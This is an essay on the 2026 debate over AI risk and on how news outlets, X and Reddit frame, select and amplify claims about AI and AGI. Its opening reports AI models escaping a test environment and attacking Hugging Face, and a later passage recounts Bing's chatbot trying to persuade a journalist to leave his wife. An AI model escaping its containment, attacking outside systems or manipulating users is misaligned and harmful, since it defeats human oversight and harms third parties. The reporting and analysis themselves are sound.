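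In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that the next month 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter asking for the ability to slow AI development down. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend (alignment), publicly agreed, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The second admission seems to have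 little value as promotion for Anthropic.

Within days, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. He also mentioned that his earlier warnings had led people to accuse him of hype and of trying to capture regulators.

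Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Evaluators based at Anthropic would either earn far less than the people they check, and soon apply for jobs there, or depend on the company's backers for their pay. This criticism is useful because it would apply however good Amodei's motives were. It is a reason to have governments appoint and pay the evaluators, but it has little bearing on whether development should slow down.

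Six academics instead disputed the truth of the warnings. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) called the expectation of imminent AGI baseless and said that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse should be minuscule. They argued that nobody has a precise route to AGI and that unforeseen bottlenecks could block progress even if AI takes over much of AI research. They blamed OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack because it had trained its models to persist, removed many safeguards and left the models running with too little supervision.

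Their account of who was to blame is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the models are harmless, since a careless company could do the same with stronger ones. Their argument also doesn't support their near-zero estimate of the risk, because if nobody knows how to reach AGI, we should be uncertain about when it will come. They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than us if we can't. Chess programs have beaten their own programmers for decades, so a machine can exceed its makers at a particular task. AI research may be much harder to master than chess, but we need evidence to know whether it is.

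The Center for AI Safety accepted that the danger was real and used it to criticise Anthropic. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work at the Center, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes the mix of signers, from Nobel laureates to Guillaume Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go faster. Some signers run AI companies and may benefit from criticism of Anthropic, just as Anthropic may benefit from its warnings. The statement didn't stop the share sale, which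 raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for a law on advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main announcement, which was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company had paused model launches and would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve its successors. The essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares went on sale, too late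 to help sell them in the offering, though a reputation for caution may still benefit a listed company.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It expects more from the 14-day wait, which would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. These forecasts depend on many assumptions about how AI research speeds up, and the group wants a much longer slowdown. But Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since Anthropic may lose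 a good part of its lead in six weeks while everyone else gains only a few more days to prepare.

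## How news organisations select and frame claims about AI

News reports are one of the main ways adults learn about new technologies, according to *AI Literacy & Communication*, a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation. Journalists and editors therefore influence how much of a promise or warning about AI, including its qualifications, reaches the public. Researchers study this through content analysis, which means reading a sample of articles and counting their features according to fixed rules. Many of these features concern framing, the choice of topic, sources and wording that makes some aspects of a story more prominent than others.

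### From study to headline

In October 2026 the press office of the University of California, Berkeley, announced a "landmark study" and claimed in the headline that ten minutes of AI use "erodes your ability to persist at hard things". Cutts (2026) reports in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* that the researchers gave people fraction problems and reading comprehension questions to work on with AI for ten minutes, then took the AI away. These participants gave up sooner than people who had never had it, but wrong answers had no consequences. The biologist Carl Bergstrom compared the experiment to giving some diggers shovels and others trowels, then taking the shovels away halfway through. Because the headline omitted the tasks and the lack of stakes, it sounded like a discovery of lasting damage.

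Rachit Dubey, one of the study's authors, complained that the press was misrepresenting it and said the authors were not to blame. Bergstrom replied that researchers can correct what their own university's press office writes, though not what a newspaper writes. Cutts agrees with Bergstrom about press releases, which look like news stories but are advertisements aimed at journalists. The Berkeley claim was unflattering to AI, so enthusiasts' findings are not the only ones that get exaggerated before they reach the public.

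The press release for a study of AI coverage changed one of the study's findings. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that 33% of the unique sources came from industry. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, said instead that a third of articles were "based on industry sources". That is a different claim, since an article that quotes one executive and three academics is hardly based on industry sources.

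In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, a study of science news in general, Pastorino and colleagues (2025) found some mention of caution, uncertainty or limitations in almost every news article they coded. Of the positive articles, 87% also presented the research as a breakthrough or novelty. No single frame was as common in tweets, though nearly half of the positive tweets used the language of breakthroughs. People who see only a post about an article may therefore miss the caveats they would usually find by reading the whole article.

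There is less research on how outlets copy one another. The misleading comparison of Astra's and Sol's benchmark scores spread because people repeated it without checking the harnesses. A news agency's omissions can also spread, since many papers print the same agency text. A specialist reporter is more likely to notice these problems, but Brennen told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms had been cutting science and technology specialists.

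### Whom journalists quote

In the British sample, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation. Industry sources outnumbered academic sources by almost two to one and government sources by six to one, and 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem it was supposed to solve. The reasons are probably partly practical, since a product launch gives a reporter something new to write about and an executive to quote, while a critic of the product may have nothing new to announce.

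*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The articles called people from companies "AI experts", but one described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat doesn't report how many articles were in the sample, and counting speakers doesn't measure how favourable their comments were.

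Vicsek and colleagues compared sources with tone. Three trained graduate students coded 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022, recording 40 variables for each, including whether it gave more emphasis to AI's benefits or its costs. Tests showed that the coders mostly agreed. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%, but the results varied greatly with the newspaper and the people it cited:

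| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Citing only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Citing people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Citing only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake included university researchers developing the system under discussion. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* notes that science reporters often rely on academics for technical understanding, but an academic can't give an independent opinion of their own invention. Journalists sometimes provided the criticism themselves. Of the *New York Times* articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

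The gap between 71% and 12% is large, but the choice of source may not have caused it. A reporter covering a product launch calls the developer, and a reporter covering a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match calls a civil rights group. The topic affects both the source and the tone. To separate the effect of the source from that of the topic, researchers would have to compare articles about the same announcement that quoted different people.

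Vicsek and colleagues conclude that the coverage was cautious, mainly because few articles used the language of hype, even though benefits dominated more often than costs. Where hype appeared, it was often limited to a sentence or two and connected to somebody from industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than hype. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and usually attracted criticism when they did. Much of the overall lead for benefits also came from *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half the articles. If the three newspapers counted equally, benefits would lead costs by only about 42% to 40%.

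### Comparisons and the impression of a general machine

In *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (2022), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen returned to British news to examine its language closely. They found that outlets shape expectations of AI through the sources they choose and the comparisons they offer. They argue that the result is an expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem".

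News coverage can give readers the impression of a general machine without mentioning AGI. Suppose one article reports that AI can detect cancer, another that it can manage renewable energy and a third that it can deliver coffee. The three systems may have almost nothing in common, but because every headline calls them AI, a reader could easily imagine one very capable machine. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University whom Nielsen quotes, complained that the media think of AI as "a single entity". His complaint is less persuasive now than it was in 2018, because the impression of a general machine no longer comes entirely from loose wording. One model, Astra, can write code, operate ordinary software and play unfamiliar games.

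Comparisons can raise or lower expectations. Some of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded as hype likened AI to electricity or fire, which implies enormous consequences without claiming any specific ability that could be tested. Other articles compared AI with what companies had promised earlier. In 2021 *The New York Times* compared IBM's Watson, which had become famous for winning a television quiz, with IBM's "grand visions" for it, and called the product a sobering example of hubris.

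CNTI's review of about two dozen studies describes a similar difference between stories about AI in general and stories about particular systems. The general stories tend to focus on the future, treat AI as inevitable and emphasise economic competition, while stories about a system already in use are more measured. The American newspapers fit this pattern fairly well. Articles that discussed only the present emphasised drawbacks more often than benefits, 48% to 39%, and those that also looked ahead were more favourable. When journalists compared AI's present with its future, they mostly expected improvement.

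### Four narratives about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the period that Vicsek and colleagues coded. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined how people talked about ChatGPT and its rivals until August 2024, using 86 *New York Times* articles, the websites of six chatbots, and public statements by 17 prominent figures such as Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton. Bareis identified four narratives that built up the hype.

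One narrative presented the chatbot as a source of knowledge. OpenAI's page invited users to "Ask me anything!", although the early ChatGPT couldn't look anything up and produced text from statistical patterns in its training data. Bareis calls this "strategic ignorance", because the companies and well-known technologists did not make these limits clear. Another narrative presented the chatbot as uncanny. The journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife, which readers could take as a sign of a hidden and possibly dangerous personality.

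In a narrative of battle, journalists described product launches as a contest between giants, with headlines about an "arms race". They used this metaphor more than the executives did. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, told *The New York Times* that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". The last narrative was about salvation or apocalypse. Bareis includes in it the 2023 open letters that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and for action against the risk of extinction.

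Bareis accuses *The New York Times* of writing clickbait headlines, taking interview remarks out of context for them, and giving executives space that could have gone to questions about their power. The examples are convincing, but they don't show how common these practices were. Bareis selected the 86 articles by hand from several hundred search results, favouring those about what chatbots could do, and interpreted them without counting how many fitted each narrative. A dramatic story also isn't necessarily an exaggeration. Roose's conversation took place, and companies did rush out competing products. A study of rhetoric can't settle whether the extinction warnings went too far, because that depends on the evidence for the risk.

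### Why the studies disagree

Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, which found "largely positive evaluations" of AI in the news. Vicsek and colleagues found caution, and Bareis found a frenzy. All three could be right, since they looked at different things.

The period studied makes a large difference. Vicsek and colleagues chose a year in which coverage had fallen from its 2019 peak and journalists were writing about disappointments such as Watson, while Bareis started with the release of ChatGPT. The type of outlet also matters, as the gap between *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* shows, but it can't explain this disagreement because both studies included *The New York Times*.

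Researchers also differ in how much of an article they read. Coverage grew so fast after ChatGPT that, according to Vicsek and colleagues, most later analyses have covered only headlines or parts of articles. One study of British headlines, which Nielsen quotes, found that they alternated between presenting AI as a solution to society's problems and as an imminent danger. Headlines have little room for qualifications, so a careful article with an alarming headline would count as alarming in a study of headlines but careful in a study of full articles. Positive coverage is also not the same as hype. *The Wall Street Journal* was the most favourable of the three American papers, yet it used no more hype language than the others and ran several articles attacking AI hype.

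Summaries of the same study can differ. Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes their result as a shift from optimism to criticism, while *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that they found both growing concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits such as better healthcare.

The negative tone of news about AI may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They added 4,000 articles from the same outlets mainly about other subjects. They used two language models to generate the moral of each story and classify its tone. Human readers checked a sample of the resulting keywords and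 judged most of them relevant.

North American stories about AI were about 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral. But North American news was more negative in general, and its AI coverage was less negative than its coverage of other subjects. The estimated chance that a North American article was negative was 33% for AI and 41% for the comparison articles. In the other regions, the chance for AI articles was 13% to 15%. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem and is better evidence that the negativity is a regional habit.

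### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Few studies examine more recent coverage. One of the larger counts, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* by the media-monitoring company Carma, covers 12,000 articles published during 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. ChatGPT featured in 36% of all coverage, and the Chinese model DeepSeek came second with 19%. These figures measure attention, which a company can attract through failures as well as promises. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy, but this doesn't show whether their claims went beyond the evidence. Neither study can show whether reporters became more careful after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025.

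The evidence on press coverage of AI in the autumn of 2026 is mainly opinion. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly that coverage of the debate left readers short of answers. Bode's accusation is serious, but falsely announcing that a machine has become conscious and is about to kill us is different from quoting Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, which accurately reports a researcher's opinion even if the estimate is wrong. Somebody would have to code the articles to find out which kind of report was more common.

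### Effects on readers

The evidence about readers is much weaker than the evidence about articles. Bareis asserts that people without specialist knowledge are highly influenced by how companies and the media frame chatbots, but did not study readers. Vicsek and colleagues more cautiously cite research in which audiences rarely adopt a frame unchanged, because education, personal values and experience of the topic all affect what people take from the news.

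*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites European surveys in which differences in coverage correlated with differences in public attitudes. Coverage may shape attitudes, but editors also write for what their readers already believe, and a country's politics may affect both. Experiments can separate these possibilities, and CNTI calls for more of them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, are a good start. But people normally see many conflicting headlines over months, and we can't infer their combined effect from a brief experiment.

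Politicians are even harder to study, because newspapers both inform them and depend on them for stories. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. She may have read it in a newspaper, or an adviser may have shown it to her. We can't tell which from the speech alone.

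## How online communities spread and exaggerate claims

Many rumours about AGI circulate on X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit for days before a newspaper prints them. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) calls X the "de facto AI town square" and names several accounts that specialise in unreleased models. Some do their own research, such as that of Tibor Blaho, who has 39,400 followers and finds unannounced features by reverse engineering AI products. Others mostly interpret posts by company staff. Axios warns that the rumour mill is "noisy and sometimes wrong".

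Rumours about AGI tend to grow in a similar way. Someone at a company drops a hint. Accounts that depend on attention repeat it, and the platform's ranking system shows more people the posts that draw reactions. Readers combine the hint with other clues into a theory, and journalists report the excitement. Any correction usually seems to get less attention. The claim can become exaggerated without anyone lying, because each person makes it only a little stronger.

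### Q* in 2023

In November 2023, Sam Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". The next day OpenAI's board dismissed him, and people wanted to know why. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) gave a partial explanation, citing two anonymous sources who said that researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said that some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards AGI.

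Reuters said that its reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. According to their source, it solved mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. This was interesting because the language models of the time were unreliable at problems with only one right answer. But school mathematics is far from a threat to humanity, and readers had to imagine how one could lead to the other. Fortune repeated the story the next morning in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023).

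The letter's existence was soon in doubt. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board never received such a letter. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people who said the same and added that it wasn't clear anyone had written one. These sources were anonymous too, so readers had to decide which unnamed people to believe. Many readers never saw the denial. The Express Tribune in Pakistan, for example, printed the Reuters report on 24 November without it.

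### Strawberry in 2024

The following summer, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing a reasoning technology under the code name Strawberry. DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* reports that OpenAI replied only with a general statement about its research. In early August, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries captioned "i love summer in the garden". @kimmonismus, which VentureBeat describes as a leading account for AI rumours, asked, "What other clues do we need?" An unidentified chatbot had also just appeared on a public website for comparing models, and people took that as another clue.

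Minutes after Altman posted his photograph, an anonymous account called iruletheworldmo told its followers "you're about to taste agi" and "Tonight, we evolve". According to John Herrman's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad* (Intelligencer, 2024), Altman replied to the account, and some enthusiasts wrongly took this as a sign that its owner had inside information. The promised release dates passed, and the Reddit community r/singularity banned any mention of the account. Marie Haynes, who writes about search engines and AI, admitted she had been duped.

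A woman calling herself Lily Ashwood joined live voice discussions on X, and listeners began to suspect that she was an unreleased OpenAI model. They analysed the background noise on her recordings and found the first name of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, hidden in hers. Ashwood said she was a single mother from Massachusetts and posted a video making fun of the episode. Some observers treated the video as further evidence that she was an AI, which meant that no denial could correct their belief.

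The rumours had some basis. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that spends more computing time on a problem before it answers. It was an important advance in reasoning, but it was not AGI. Herrman argues that cryptic posts from staff and secrecy about products built anticipation "in ways that materially benefit OpenAI". That seems right, but it doesn't show that the company planned the frenzy, and some employees publicly asked people to calm down.

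### Altman's request in January 2025

By January 2025, OpenAI was testing o1's successor, o3, and its staff sounded elated. Stephen McAleer, a researcher there, wrote that he missed working on AI "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed a reason why people at OpenAI were "almost euphorically" optimistic. According to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, he argued that models like o3 could produce the data for training better models, so OpenAI might have reached the point where AI could soon take over AI research. Others could examine this technical argument, but Branwen also used the mood at OpenAI as evidence for it. As the theory spread, it fed a cruder rumour that OpenAI had already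 achieved AGI in secret.

Noam Brown, a leading researcher at OpenAI, complained of "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. On 20 January, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month. He also asked his followers to lower their expectations, a request quoted in the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025).

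This correction did reach the press, probably because it came from the chief executive. Denials from unnamed sources or from an anonymous account's embarrassed followers lack that advantage, though nobody seems to have measured how widely any of them spread. Altman had also helped create the excitement he was complaining about, and he soon added to it again. In June he wrote that "the takeoff has started", and Fortune (2025) reported another round of speculation about what he had seen.

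### "Something Big Is Happening"

The most widely seen claim of early 2026 was stated plainly in a 5,000-word essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, which Matt Shumer posted on X on 10 February. Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, compared the moment to February 2020, when most people were not yet taking Covid seriously.

Shumer's main evidence was his own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product that needed no corrections. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the version that Fortune printed the next day, Shumer (2026) predicted that law, finance, medicine and other office work would go the same way. The longer original also cited measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which showed that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

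Matt Shumer's essay had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of more than 80 million. These figures count how often X displayed the post, not how many people read it, and X's metrics are not always reliable, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). Even Pavón, who criticised the essay in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, mistakenly wrote that people had "read" it over 70 million times.

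Pavón objected that Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal and that the comparison with Covid fails, because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas a firm has to buy AI, adapt to it and answer for its mistakes. Shumer had conceded that regulation and legal liability would slow adoption in some industries, but only long after his opening about the pandemic. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

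The hype in Shumer's account came mostly from generalising his own experience as a programmer to everybody's job. He gives good evidence of what AI did for his programming, but weaker evidence about other professions, where he relied mainly on conversations with lawyers. Software is also unusually easy to check, because the AI can open the app, click the buttons and fix what doesn't work. It can't try out a contract in the same way. His claim that progress had not stalled has held up well, as Astra's results seven months later show. But his description of finished work that needs no corrections is hard to reconcile with the test Hong described, in which no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

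He also had something to gain. He asked readers to share the essay and to follow him on X for advice about the best models. Later, on CNBC, he described his "core message" as a suggestion that workers start using and experimenting with AI. That advice is sensible, but it is much less likely to spread widely than a comparison with the pandemic.

### What ranking systems amplify

X's default feed chooses posts partly by predicting which ones a user will react to. Researchers compare it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows, to measure the effect of this selection.

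*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the top ten posts from the engagement and chronological feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. The users rated each post without being told which feed it came from. Posts from the engagement feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much posts normally vary), more anxiety (by 0.23) and more hostility towards political opponents. Users liked the engagement feed's posts very slightly more overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. So people react to some posts they say they would rather not see.

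Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. For users who already had the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they have discovered.

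If the same holds for AI, a user who clicks on one exciting rumour may long afterwards see more from the account that posted it and less from reporters who check such rumours. This is a guess, because neither experiment separated posts about AI from the rest, and X has changed since 2023. The 2024 audit *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* also gives some reason for doubt, since it found that the algorithmic timeline had less news but of better quality.

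Studies of AI communities mostly measure things like trust and sentiment, which don't show how much people exaggerate. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) tracks trust and distrust in Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) classifies stories and comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, as positive, negative or neutral towards AI.

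A Brazilian team came closer by checking the content of 5,000 Instagram and TikTok posts about generative AI. The team's finding is the title of Mendes's (2026) report, *Four out of every ten social media posts contain misinformation*. That figure covers all kinds of mistakes about generative AI, and claims about AGI can only be part of it. To learn whether X favours exaggerated claims about AGI, researchers would have to collect accurate and exaggerated posts about the same events and compare how many people each feed showed them to.

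People can also learn from online excitement. Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi studied 200,000 posts on X from the five months after ChatGPT's launch. The University of St Andrews press release *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) calls that period a "mass, real-time learning event". People were trying the chatbot and comparing results in public, which they could not do with Q*.

### Information cascades

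In September 2025, Altman read a Reddit thread full of praise for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and assumed bots had written it, although he knew Codex really was growing. According to Fortune (2025), one explanation he considered was that the "Extremely Online crowd drifts together in very correlated ways". Economists have a model of how opinions can converge like this even when everyone is sincere and sensible.

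Suppose people take turns saying publicly whether AGI will arrive by 2035, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

Anna goes first and follows her evidence, so she is right with probability 0.6. Ben can infer Anna's evidence from her answer. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he repeats her answer, and if it conflicts, he tosses a coin to choose his answer. Ben therefore agrees with Anna with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 when she is right and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 when she is wrong.

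| After Anna and Ben have answered | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Both are wrong | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| They disagree | 0.24 |

Now suppose Anna and Ben both said yes, but the next person, Chloe, has evidence for no. Her evidence is exactly as strong as Anna's, so the two cancel out. That leaves Ben's answer, which is slightly more likely if yes is true (0.8) than if it is false (0.7), so Chloe should say yes. She would also have said yes if her own evidence had supported it, so Dev, who answers next, can't learn anything about her evidence from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence.

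If Anna and Ben disagree, their answers cancel out and Chloe is in the same position as Anna was. After ten people, the chance that every pair has disagreed is below one in a thousand. In the long run, about 37% of cascades are wrong (0.28 ÷ (0.48 + 0.28)), whereas one person judging alone would be wrong 40% of the time.

So a thousand people in a cascade are barely more reliable than any one of them, because nearly everyone after Ben kept their evidence to themselves. If just 101 people had written down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

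A cascade is also fragile. If somebody published one more piece of evidence for "no", as strong as Chloe's, people whose own evidence also pointed to "no" would start saying so. A community can therefore change its mind abruptly after a small surprise.

### Forums and AI companies

Unlike the people in the model, members of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI, usually publish their arguments, so later readers can check the evidence and not just count conclusions. This should prevent some cascades, but not all of them. Ten posts that rely on the same benchmark contain only one piece of evidence, and a member who states only a median year (the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not) reveals none. Some members may also keep doubts to themselves to avoid the consequences of dissenting, which would make the agreement look even stronger.

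Staff at AI companies may have seen results that outsiders haven't, but they also talk mainly to one another and, as Ó hÉigeartaigh noted, tend to have high expectations from the start. Outsiders who see only an optimistic post can't tell whether it reflects a new result or the general optimism among colleagues.

The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that agreement can be stronger evidence for one claim than for another. Fortune (2026) reports that three safety researchers at the company, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account on X. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The researchers were in a good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan for controlling superintelligence, so on that question several accounts are better evidence than one. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the chance of extinction,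 because they share much of their evidence and have probably discussed it many times.

Eli Lifland has acknowledged such influence on his own forecasts. In 2021 he discounted the views of people interested in AI safety because he assumed they were biased towards short timelines or selected for them. By mid-2024 his median year for AGI had moved from 2038 to 2035. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he writes that he forgets why, but thinks it was partly due to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". This three-year shift is a small part of the change since 2021, when his median was 2060. He attributes most of his other revisions to faster-than-expected progress or the results of forecasting models.

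Lifland may have been right to listen. If your evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time and a better-informed friend's does so 80% of the time, siding with your friend when you disagree will make you right in about 73% of those cases. Even Chloe did better by following Anna and Ben than by trusting herself. But somebody else would be wrong to count hers as a third independent opinion.

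Forecasters can avoid misleading others in this way by writing down their own estimate before they hear from their colleagues, and publishing it along with the revised one. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it lists its models' outputs separately from its authors' overall judgements.

### Sceptical communities

The same process can make people too confident that AI is a fraud. A screenshot of a chatbot's silly mistake is easy to share but hard to interpret, because nobody can see how many correct answers came before it. If the first few people in a group conclude that the technology doesn't work, later members may dismiss their own good experiences as luck. Ranking posts by engagement could also help spread this view, since mockery of AI enthusiasts is the kind of hostile post that Milli and colleagues found more of in the engagement feed.

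Sceptics can also be selective about which rumours they remember. In *The Influentists*, Carette complains that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI often post teasers about AGI months before their companies release disappointing models. That has happened, but a fair count would also include the Strawberry rumours, which preceded a real advance.

The British opinion site UnHerd compared AI enthusiasts to followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and called the reaction to Shumer's essay "a classic social contagion or psychosis". The site also pointed out that AI companies pay influencers, but that isn't evidence that anyone paid Shumer. Many of his readers had probably used the tools he described and could judge part of the essay for themselves.

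Some sceptics read hidden meanings into other people's behaviour, much as the strawberry-watchers did. On the journalist Max Read's newsletter, a reader discussed an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI and expected AGI soon. Buchanan struggled to explain why the government had not planned for the social disruption, and the reader thought this was obviously because neither he nor his colleagues really believed it would happen. That may be true, but governments often fail to prepare for things they expect.

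## What sceptics gain and lose

The people in the cascade example wanted only to be right. Most people who comment on AI also have careers to consider, because employers, journals and audiences judge them by what they say. Economists have worked out how this can distort forecasts, mostly by studying investors and stock analysts. Their results help explain why some people keep their doubts about AI to themselves while others make a living from theirs.

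### Reputational herding

Reputational herding means following the majority because being wrong alone damages a person's reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. This wastes information that society could have used, but it can be rational for the manager.

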